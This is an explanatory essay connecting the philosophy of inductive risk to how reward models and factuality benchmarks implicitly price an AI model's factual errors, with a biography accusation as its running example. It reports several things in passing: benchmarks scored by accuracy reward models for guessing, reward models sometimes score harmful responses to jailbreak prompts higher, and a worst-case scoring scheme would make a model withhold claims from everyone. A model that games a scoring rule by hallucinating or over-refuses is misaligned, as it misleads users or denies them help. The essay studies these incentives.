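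### Rudner, Jeffrey and the value of being wrong

In the 1950s, philosophers of science had much the same argument about how sure scientists should be before they accept a hypothesis. Many wanted to keep values out of that decision. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes how they separated the discovery of a theory, which culture and personality might influence, from its justification, which was supposed to rest on reason and evidence alone.

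Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. He focused on this step because it is part of a scientist's work, whereas an opponent could reply to the usual arguments, such as that scientists choose which problems to study, by saying that this choice comes before the science begins. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

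Rudner compared two quality-control hypotheses: that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We would want to be much surer about the drug. He thought the point applied to all of science, and wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had required before they accepted that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. The threshold formula puts his claim in numerical form for cases where someone can measure the gains and losses on one scale.

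Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, but he concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus. A doctor may want to give the vaccine to children, and a veterinarian may want to give it to pet monkeys, but the intended use can't be determined from the hypothesis. The evidence might be strong enough for the monkeys but too weak for the children. In that case, a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will fail either the doctor or the veterinarian.

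Applying the strictest standard to every use doesn't solve the problem because, as Jeffrey says, it would be wrong for every less demanding one. In the biography example, a model that always used the directory's threshold of 0.95 would withhold the claim and score 0. If 90% of uses were private, stating the claim would score 0.62 on average.

Jeffrey thought the scientist could either give the doctor and the veterinarian the same probability and let each of them decide, or make a separate decision for each use. He favored giving the probability, though he didn't find this view fully satisfactory. It requires a sound theory of how evidence supports hypotheses. It also doesn't look much like ordinary science, since books on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving each a probability.

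Rudner had answered this kind of proposal three years earlier. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and must also have judged the evidence for that to be good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He still counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it, but he thought they wouldn't rescue the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

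In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to the uncertain choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion, where errors can also do harm. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, for example, pathologists had to decide whether borderline liver slides showed tumors, and experts disagreed about the same slides. Counting doubtful slides as tumors makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to stricter regulation than necessary, but if they aren't counted, a real danger may go unnoticed. Any probability calculated from the counts already depends on these choices, so scientists can't leave the whole value judgment to someone else by reporting only the probability.

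### A system that has to choose its words

Rudner's first premise fits a language model at least as well as it fits a scientist. A scientist can publish measurements without drawing a conclusion, but a model writing a biography must either include the sentence about falsified accounts or leave it out. Jeffrey describes a similar difficulty for someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. A gambler can adjust a bet to match a degree of belief, but a skater "cannot arrange to fall in only part way". The model has some intermediate options, such as adding a caution or asking what the biography is for, but these don't help someone who reads the claim on another site without the caution.

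Jeffrey's observation about the vaccine hypothesis also applies to the request for a biography. His preferred solution, reporting a probability and leaving the decision to the doctor, works only in some settings. A board member who reads that the claim is 90% likely to be true can call the former employer before voting. But if the directory company posts the text automatically, nobody is there to make that kind of decision. Saying on the page that there is a 90% chance the sister falsified accounts would hurt her almost as much as stating it as fact.

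A probability after every sentence would also make a biography unpleasant to read. OpenAI's preprint makes a similar point with the awkward sentence "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." Researchers are training models to report probabilities, and a reliable probability would supply p in the threshold rule, but someone would still have to supply L.

Rudner's objection that reporting a probability means accepting a claim about that probability seems less troubling when a computer program uses the number only internally. A program can calculate 0.9, compare it with a threshold of 0.95 and leave the sentence out without asserting that the probability is 0.9. The objection matters more once the model gives the number to a reader, because the number is then another claim that can be wrong. If claims like this one are true only 70% of the time, a board member who trusts the stated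 90% may decide not to call the employer.

A model usually expresses its uncertainty in words, and choosing those words can require a value judgment. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion partly by looking at the form in which scientists must communicate their results. Similarly, a model that can write "probably" or "almost certainly" has to cover many different probabilities with a few phrases. If it is 93% sure, either phrase might do, and the better choice depends on what the reader is likely to do after reading it. In choosing a phrase, the model therefore makes the kind of value judgment that Jeffrey wanted to leave to the reader.

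Douglas's argument about earlier choices applies mainly to developers. To find out whether a model is calibrated, they have to decide which of its past claims were true, and some cases will be borderline. If a grader accepts "she was forced out over the accounts" as a correct description of an administrator who resigned during an audit, the model's accuracy will look better than it should. When the model then gives 90% confidence to an accusation of fraud, that figure will be too high, whatever threshold the accusation has to meet.

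The developer also has to choose the penalty, and leaving it unstated still sets one. Rudner warned that scientists who ignore their value judgments end up making them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". A developer who gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else has set the penalty L to 0 for every use, including the directory page.

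## What a reward model learns when it cannot see the use

When a reward model supplies the scores, the penalty for a factual error comes from the labelers' choices and the formula that turns those choices into numbers.

### From choices to scores

Ouyang and colleagues split each labeler's ranking into pairs of answers to the same prompt, so a ranking of nine answers supplied 36 pairs. Training tries to make a quantity called the loss small, and for each pair the loss is

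loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeler preferred (the winner) and y_l is the other answer (the loser). The reward model gives answer y the score r(x, y). The function σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) turns any number d into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm. If the winner scores 2 points more than the loser, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points less, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores toward the right order. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons.

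Labelers often disagree about a pair. If a share q of them prefers answer A to answer B, the average loss is smallest when σ of the score gap equals q, which means that

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log( q / (1 − q) )

The right-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A.

| Share of labelers who prefer A | Score gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

The gap measures how often people prefer A, not how much better A is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one. In the second pair, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so both gaps are about the same size.

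### The price of an error that the scores imply

These scores still imply a penalty for errors. Suppose, using invented percentages, that labelers prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer 75% of the time. The score gaps are log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. If "I don't know" scores 0, the right answer scores 2.20 and the wrong one −1.10. Dividing by 2.20 puts these scores on the scale of the threshold rule, so the error penalty L is 0.5 and the confidence threshold is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third.

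A language model trained to maximize these scores should therefore state any claim it considers more than one-third likely to be true. The same threshold applies to the brother's chat and the directory page, because the reward model receives the same prompt and answer in both cases. The page needed 95% confidence with the penalties used earlier, but with the penalty the labelers implied, a 40% chance that the sister falsified accounts would be enough to put the accusation online.

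Stricter labelers would raise the penalty for a wrong answer, but the log-odds make a high penalty very hard to reach. For the penalty L to be 19 while right answers still beat "I don't know" 90% of the time, the reward gap between "I don't know" and a wrong answer would have to be 19 × 2.20, or about 42. Labelers would have to choose the wrong answer over "I don't know" only about once in a billion billion comparisons. L could also reach 19 if labelers preferred "I don't know" to a wrong answer 95% of the time but preferred a right answer to "I don't know" only 54% of the time, which would mean they hardly care whether they get an answer. Someone who values answers and also thinks a published error is serious has no realistic way to express this by choosing between two responses.

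The calculation also assumes that labelers recognize the wrong answer. Suppose they catch it half the time and otherwise treat it as right. They then prefer "I don't know" in 75% of the comparisons where they catch the error and 10% of those where they miss it, or 42.5% overall. The wrong answer now scores 0.30 higher than "I don't know", so guessing scores higher than abstaining however small the chance of being right. Labelers who are better at checking facts would correct this, but their comparisons would still produce the same penalty for an error regardless of how the answer is used.

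### When labelers imagine different uses

Labelers who don't know how an answer will be used may imagine a use themselves. Suppose they compare a biography that states the accusation with one that leaves it out, and 70% imagine casual use and prefer the first, while 30% imagine publication and prefer the second. The log-odds in favor of the first biography are then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Suppose that stating the claim gains 1 point in casual use and loses 10 points in publication. If the labelers' guesses match how people really use the biographies, the expected value of the specific biography is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10, or −2.3. The reward model still gives it the higher score, even though it does more harm than good. If the loss in publication were 1,000 points, the expected value would be −299.3, but the score gap would still be 0.85 because the labelers would make the same choices.

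The guesses may also be wrong. With these values, stating the claim is the better choice on average only if more than about 91% of use is casual. If the true figure were 95%, the reward model would have favored the better single rule by luck.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for information like this, which affects the labelers' choices but isn't given to the reward model. Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but very costly for the students who need the money.

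Each customer in that example knows their own income, but a labeler judging the biography doesn't know how anyone will use it, so the hidden context is only the labeler's guess about its use.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats another answer drawn from the same set. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores.

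The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose labelers rank the specific biography, the cautious one and a refusal to write any biography, and 60% of them imagine casual use while 40% imagine publication. The 60% rank the answers in that order. The 40% rank the cautious biography first, the refusal second and the specific biography last.

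| Answer | Beats specific | Beats cautious | Beats refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific biography | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious biography | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The cautious biography wins, although 60% of labelers prefer the specific one to it. Without the refusal, the specific biography would have won. Whether the reward model favors stating the accusation can therefore depend on whether the answers happened to include refusals, which has nothing to do with how much the accusation would harm the sister.

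Another of their results explains why large losses have so little effect. Within each context, the Borda count replaces an answer's value with its percentile rank among the possible answers. It then averages these percentiles across contexts. If the accusation is already the worst thing a published biography could contain, making it a hundred times more harmful can't lower its rank. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, since a method that gave full weight to extreme preferences could let a small group with very strong views dominate.

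Hidden context is sometimes harmless. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently, preference learning provably ranks the answers by their expected value. That condition might roughly hold for labelers' moods or small differences in taste. It does not hold for publication, which hardly changes the value of a sentence about where the sister went to college but greatly changes the value of one about fraud.

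Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model produce a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that something the model can't see is affecting people's choices. They tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which labelers had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. One version attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves when trained on the helpfulness half alone, 77% when trained on the harmlessness half alone, and only 53% when trained on both. The method had therefore detected that the combined data was missing information.

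The researchers then used the ranges to make the reward model more cautious. They gave it pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25% of cases. A second version of their method did so in 32% of cases when it used average scores, but in only 13% when it scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66%.

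That is a good result for jailbreaks, where the harmful response is rarely the right one, but it would be less useful for the biography. A reward model that scored the specific biography by its worst cases would lead to the claim being withheld from everyone, including the casual users who would have benefited. The range shows that labelers disagree, but not how the answer to a particular request will be used. It also comes from the same comparisons as before, so it adds no information about whether an error would lose 10 points or 1,000 if published.

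### Why rankings cannot settle trade-offs

Even if labelers always knew what was at stake, their rankings would omit some of that knowledge, because a ranking records which answer is better but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only rankings can always find the model its developer would most prefer.

The proof needs just two models and two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to prompt 1, and the second gives the better answer to prompt 2. Two developers agree on both judgments, but one cares more about prompt 1 and wants the first model, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and wants the second. If both developers rank the answers to each prompt, they produce the same data. Any training method will then produce the same model for both, so one developer will get the wrong model.

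In an illustration of this, one model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, while another gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far more valuable.

Whitfill and Slocum suggest asking labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments from five labelers, using conversations from Anthropic's data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The labelers didn't actually pay, and they reported that naming an amount made each comparison take roughly 6 to 10% longer. In one high-value example, a user asked about common data structures, and the worse answer was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In a low-value example, both answers correctly explained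 the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

To test whether the amounts helped, the researchers used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could practically be asked which whole model they preferred. Training on the amounts picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary training on comparisons. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and training on the amounts was right in 92% of those.

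The researchers also trained full chatbots on the real data. Both methods led to the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time with amounts and 51.1% without. When the researchers weighted each case by its value to the labelers, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Where responses differed only in style, the model trained on amounts agreed with labelers 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the model trained without them. As one would hope, the method gave up some agreement on style to get more of the important cases right, though the gains were modest.

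Asking labelers for amounts of money would help with the elevator and the acronym, where the stakes are clear from the question. It would not be enough for the biography, because a labeler who can't see how the answer will be used doesn't know what amount to give. If 70% of labelers valued the specific biography at +1 and 30% at −10, the average would at least be −2.3, the correct value for a single rule covering every use. But the amounts measure what an improvement is worth to the labeler, and someone imagining the directory company's position might offer very little to avoid an error that mostly harms the sister.

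Other researchers have tried to recover the strength of preferences without asking labelers for amounts. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset in which four labelers judged each comparison, and treated agreement among them as a sign of a strong preference. This improved accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by 3 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Labelers' response times were not a useful signal. Agreement probably helps by separating clear cases from doubtful ones, but it can't show that the dangerous medical advice is worse than the spelling error, because all four labelers would agree about both.

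### When scores for different prompts have to be comparable

The pairwise loss leaves part of the scores completely undetermined. Take any reward model and add a number c(x) to every score, where c(x) can be different for each prompt but is the same for all answers to one prompt. The gap between two answers becomes

[r(x, y_w) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + c(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the loss, because the number cancels when two of those answers are compared. A reward model could score every answer about elevators 50 points higher than every answer about acronyms and fit the labelers' choices equally well. So if an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, we can't conclude that the first answer is better, or that less is at stake in the second.

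The constant c(x) is harmless when a system only has to choose among answers to one prompt, or when a developer trains a language model to raise its average score. Every answer to a prompt gets the same c(x), so the constant doesn't affect which answer scores highest. Training does depend on the size of the gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum show that two sets of scores express the same preferences over models only if one can be turned into the other by adding a constant for each prompt and multiplying all the scores by a single positive number. Doubling the gaps on medical prompts alone would change which model is best.

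If a language model could give the best possible answer to every prompt, the relative size of the gaps between answers wouldn't matter, since each prompt could be handled separately. But a model has limited capacity, and improving some answers can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples during an ordinary training run on comparisons. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts was higher than at the start. With comparison data, the stakes play no part in determining which answers get worse.

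The penalty for drifting from the starting model forces similar trade-offs even when capacity is ample. Ouyang and colleagues subtract from each score a term that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the starting model's. A single coefficient, β, sets the strength of this penalty for every prompt. When a prompt has two possible answers, the best compromise between score and penalty is

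new odds = starting odds × e^(gap / β)

Suppose the starting model makes the spelling error half the time on one prompt and gives the dangerous medical advice half the time on another. If 99% of labelers prefer the better answer in each case, the reward gap between the two answers is 4.60 on both prompts. With β set to 5, training reduces both errors from 50% to about 29%. If the gap for the medical advice were ten times as large, to reflect the danger, training with the same β would reduce that error to about one in 10,000. A developer could lower β to reduce both errors further, but this would let the model drift further from the starting model on every prompt, including those where the reward model's scores are inaccurate.

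The constants matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a large pool of answers as training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this with six reward models and a set of answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Selecting by raw score gave sets with average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. *Poolwise* then subtracted from each score the same reward model's average score for other answers to that prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by between 0.07 and 0.33 points.

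So the level of these models' scores contained useful information, even though the pairwise loss does not constrain that level and three of the six models were trained only on pairwise preferences. This information was about how helpful people found the answers to each prompt on average. The experiment gives no evidence that the level also reflects how much harm an error would do.

### Reward models that barely use the prompt

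Even a prompt that reveals the use helps only if the reward model takes the prompt into account, which pairwise training doesn't guarantee. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that most pairs of answers appear only once in the training data. A reward model can therefore reduce its loss by learning which answers look better in general, such as longer ones, without considering what the user asked.

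They found signs of this in QRM-Llama3-8B, a published reward model. When they replaced the prompts with others from the same dataset, the score gaps between preferred and rejected answers stayed centered on their original values. In another experiment, they added copies of examples from a human preference dataset to the training data. Each copy's prompt had an extra sentence asking for the shortest or longest possible answer, which made the originally rejected answer the right choice. A reward model could have used that sentence to rank the answers correctly in both the originals and the copies. But with ordinary training, a small model came to prefer the originally rejected answers in general, and its average accuracy on RewardBench was 46%, compared with 52% without the copies.

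Mao and colleagues largely corrected this by concentrating training on pairs that the model could not already tell apart from the answers alone, which brought accuracy back to 52%. On ordinary preference data, the same method raised a larger reward model's average accuracy from 72% to 82%. Some of the neglect of prompts therefore comes from how developers train reward models, and changing the training can reduce it.

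Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, went further and removed the question. They had a language model write 16 solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems and used reward models to pick the best. The chosen solutions were right 66.5% of the time on average when the reward models had the question and 66.1% when they didn't. This is weaker evidence that reward models neglect the question than it seems, because these had trained on whether solutions were correct, rather than on people's preferences, and a worked solution usually repeats the important parts of the question. Changing the numbers in the question affected the scores much more than deleting the question, so the reward models were evidently comparing the solution with the question when they could.

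Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found much greater sensitivity to the prompt. They scored each answer under its own prompt and under four randomly chosen wrong ones. For five of the reward models they tested, between 88% and 99% of answers scored highest under their own prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Pairing two biographies of the sister with a prompt about sesame seeds makes both irrelevant, so both scores should fall, but the gap between the scores, which Mao and colleagues measured, can stay the same. A reward model may thus be very good at detecting off-topic answers even if the prompt has little effect on how it ranks two relevant ones. How a biography will be used affects which of two relevant versions is better.

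*RMGAP* (2026) tests this more directly, with prompts that make the desired style clear. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another asks for an explanation suited to a community safety workshop for teenagers. The reward model has to prefer the answer that fits the prompt. Two Skywork reward models that do well on standard tests chose correctly in 65% and 70% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so they were using the information, but not reliably. A prompt that only hints at publication would probably affect their scores even less.

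### Would more labels or a larger reward model help?

More labels or a larger reward model would not solve these problems. More labels do reduce noise. If 70% of all labelers would prefer the specific biography to the cautious one, the share in a sample of 100 might easily be 65% or 75%, while in a sample of 10,000 it would almost always be between 69% and 71%. The larger sample would bring the score gap reliably closer to 0.85, but the expected value of stating the claim would still be −2.3.

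Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even with unlimited comparisons of every pair of answers, no method that learns only from these comparisons can always rank the answers correctly by expected value, because sets of values that require different rankings can produce identical comparisons.

A larger reward model might infer more from the prompt about how the answer will be used. For instance, it could learn that requests with a fixed word count and a standard layout often come from companies that publish the results, and score accusations in those answers more strictly. That would help where such clues exist and the labelers' choices reflect them. But when the brother and the directory company type exactly the same words, the prompt contains no clue to which of them sent it, so a reward model of any size gives the same answer the same score in both cases.

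Showing the use to the reward model but not to the labelers wouldn't solve the problem either. Whether a request was marked "private" or "public", 70% of labelers would still prefer the specific biography, so the reward model would correctly learn that the mark makes no difference to their choices.

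## How tests of factual accuracy price errors, and what changes when context is added

Developers and their customers compare finished language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Each rule implies an error penalty L, as the labelers' choices did, and L can usually be calculated from the scoring formula.

### Accuracy makes guessing free

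The most common scoring rule is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. It gives wrong answers no penalty (L = 0), so a model scores best by answering every question, however unsure it is.

Researchers at OpenAI reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and software repair, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. A language model grades its answers from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Where that happens, L is negative, and a model scores higher by making something up than by saying that it doesn't know.

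### A test that subtracts points

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark that does penalize wrong answers. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and their benchmark began with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and software. A second language model marks each answer, and the score is

score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

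Here c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct answers, partially correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, so L is 1 and the confidence threshold is 50%. A partially correct answer counts the same as an abstention. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and earns nothing, while "28.0" is wrong and loses a point.

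Jackson and colleagues argue that this score matches how useful a model is in practice. This is true only for uses where an error does about as much harm as a right answer does good.

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that refused every question would have come fourth. Models have since improved a great deal. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced questions that had become too easy. Even on this harder set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.

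The models' ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and scored 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right, so it got about 58.6% right and 4.6% wrong. The table shows what the same answers would score under other penalties.

| Error penalty L | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
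|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 9 | 17 | −130 |
| 19 | −29 | −350 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice if L is below about 0.54, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better above that. At 19, the penalty used earlier for the directory page, both do worse than a model that never answers. This overstates the danger in ordinary use, because the questions are meant to be hard for anyone but an expert. The models might also have abstained more often if they had known that errors were so expensive. (Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, took the top two places for accuracy in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).)

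Artificial Analysis also uses this test in a general ranking, the Intelligence Index, with a different penalty. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model got wrong or skipped. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 5 wrong, and skips 35. If it answers one of the skipped questions, a right answer adds 0.084 points to its index and a wrong one subtracts 0.125, so L is about 1.5.

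For a model with 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 skipped, another error also lowers the score by 0.125 points, but another right answer adds only 0.036. This is because the right answer shrinks the group of questions the model failed to get right, so the model's 20 errors make up a larger share of that group. L for this model is about 3.5. The penalty therefore depends on each model's own record and doesn't reflect how anyone will use the answers.

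Some tests of professional work give no credit to work with serious errors. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. But if a memo has to meet every criterion to earn credit, the penalty for a doubtful claim ranges from nothing to almost all the credit, depending on the rest of the memo. Suppose a memo needs one more precedent to meet the last criterion, and the model is 30% sure that a case it remembers is real. The memo fails without the case, so citing it can't lower the score. If the memo already meets every criterion, adding the same case can only lose the credit. A lawyer would want the model to leave the case out in both situations, because filing an invented precedent is worse than filing a thin memo.

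### Biographies scored claim by claim

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests models by having them write biographies. A program splits each biography into short claims and checks them against Wikipedia. A model's score is the average share of claims that Wikipedia supports, excluding any biography the model declines to write.

The formula for FActScore doesn't contain a penalty, but it implies one. Suppose a biography has n claims, a share F of them supported, and the model is considering another claim that has probability p of being right. The expected share after adding it is

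(nF + p) / (n + 1)

Adding a claim raises the expected score only when the claim's probability of being right, p, is greater than F, the accuracy of the rest of the biography. The penalty L is therefore F / (1 − F). A model whose other claims are 90% right faces a penalty of 9, while one whose other claims are 60% right faces a penalty of 1.5. This gives the less reliable model more reason to add a doubtful claim, which is the opposite of what the person described would want.

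The score also treats all false claims alike. If a biography of the sister makes 20 claims, one error lowers the score to 95%, whether it is a wrong birthplace or an invented conviction for fraud. Two wrong dates lower it to 90%, so a developer choosing between versions by score would prefer the one with the invented conviction. The penalty for an accusation can also depend on how many details it includes. If the model makes up a court and a year for the conviction, the program may count three false claims instead of one.

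### Weighing errors by severity

Professional translators have a framework for weighting errors by severity, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A reviewer gives each error in a translation a type and a severity. In a common weighting, a minor error counts for 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. The reviewer adds up the points and adjusts for the length of the text, and the client sets a limit for what is acceptable.

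The severity levels depend on the text's purpose. A major error seriously reduces how well the text serves that purpose, and a critical error makes the text unfit for it or creates a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm. A wrong figure might be minor in a rough translation that an engineer reads to see whether a document is relevant, but critical in a medical device's operating instructions. Whoever orders the translation specifies its purpose and audience beforehand, so reviewers have the information that Ouyang and colleagues' labelers lacked. By these definitions, the false accusation against the sister would be critical on the directory page, and a wrong graduation year would probably be minor.

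MQM would need some changes before it could supply the error penalty L. Its weights compare errors with one another, while L compares an error with a right answer. A model writing a biography can also often leave out a doubtful sentence, but in translation an omission is itself an error. And MQM's top weight may be too low. It counts a critical error as 25 times as bad as a minor one, but in the biography example's invented figures, posting the false sentence multiplied the harm by about 270.

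Medical researchers have also built tests that weigh the severity of errors. NOHARM, which David Wu and colleagues released in December 2025, uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors consulted specialists. Experts made 12,747 ratings of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. The ratings included how much harm each action could do. Of the 31 language models tested, the worst made recommendations that carried a risk of severe harm in 22.2% of cases. The best models were about 10 percentage points safer than generalist physicians. Safety scores correlated only moderately (0.61 to 0.64) with results on existing tests of general ability and medical knowledge, so a test that counts all errors equally is a poor substitute for one that weighs severity.

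Omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, accounted for 76.6% of the harmful errors. The threshold rule as stated so far doesn't account for this harm, because it gives abstaining a score of 0. If a patient needs urgent treatment, leaving out the right advice can do as much damage as giving the wrong advice. Raising only the penalty for false statements could therefore make a medical model more dangerous by training it to leave things out. By contrast, leaving a doubtful accusation out of the sister's biography does most readers little harm.

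Two reviewers can agree that a sentence is false and still disagree about how serious the error is. On the translation scale, if they rate the same error one level apart, their penalties differ by a factor of five. Reviewers are most likely to disagree when the harm depends on circumstances they have to imagine. One may treat a wrong birthplace as trivial, while another thinks of an official whose eligibility for office depends on it. Telling both how the text will be used should remove that disagreement, but it wouldn't settle a dispute about values, such as whether a missed diagnosis is as bad as an unnecessary operation.

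### Giving judges the missing context

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, proposed a general way to add context to existing tests. They started with 3,580 questions from five datasets and kept 1,881 that three language models agreed needed more context. The models then wrote follow-up questions with possible answers. A follow-up to "Is coffee good for you?" might establish that the user has high blood pressure. People checked a sample, and the majority judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

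The researchers compared three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the judges saw the added context. In the second, only the judges saw it, and in the third, both did. For each pair and condition, three people judged each of 100 examples, and five language models judged the full set.

Agreement among human judges rose from between 66 and 71% to between 74 and 76% when both the models and the judges saw the context, though the increase was statistically significant for only one pair of models. Agreement here is the average share of judges who chose the most popular option, so three people flipping coins between two answers would score 75%. Judges could also call a tie, which lowers the chance figure somewhat, but human agreement was still not far above chance. Agreement among the model judges rose by about 3 to 11 points.

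The effect on rankings also differed between people and model judges. The table shows how often each kind of judge preferred GPT-4o and how often Gemini 1.5 Flash. The remaining cases were ties.

| | No context | Context for judges only | Context for judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% / 49% | 41% / 51% | 53% / 33% |
| Model judges | 39% / 53% | 54% / 46% | 68% / 32% |

In the middle column, as in the first, the models answered without context, and people's ranking hardly changed. It reversed only when the models could use the context too. The model judges reversed their ranking as soon as they saw the context, and did the same for the other two pairs. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model judges check mechanically whether an answer meets each condition, which magnifies small differences. The human results are therefore weak evidence that context changes which of two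 existing answers people prefer. They more strongly support the conclusion that some models adapt to context better than others.

Most of the added context concerned what the user wanted, such as a budget or a level of detail, and none of the judges had to decide how much an error would matter. But the researchers' list of commonly missing information includes the intended audience and the reason for asking. Researchers could therefore use the same method to tell a judge that a biography is going into a public directory.

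### The same advice for different people

More recently, in *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues directly assessed how much harm health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could do. They based the questions on Reddit posts and left out any details about the person asking.

Professionals in health care and finance wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The profiles covered 14 factors, including income, debt and health, and a highly vulnerable client had several problems at once. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and again for particular clients, with nearly the same instructions each time. The table gives the range of average scores across the three models.

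| What the judge knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
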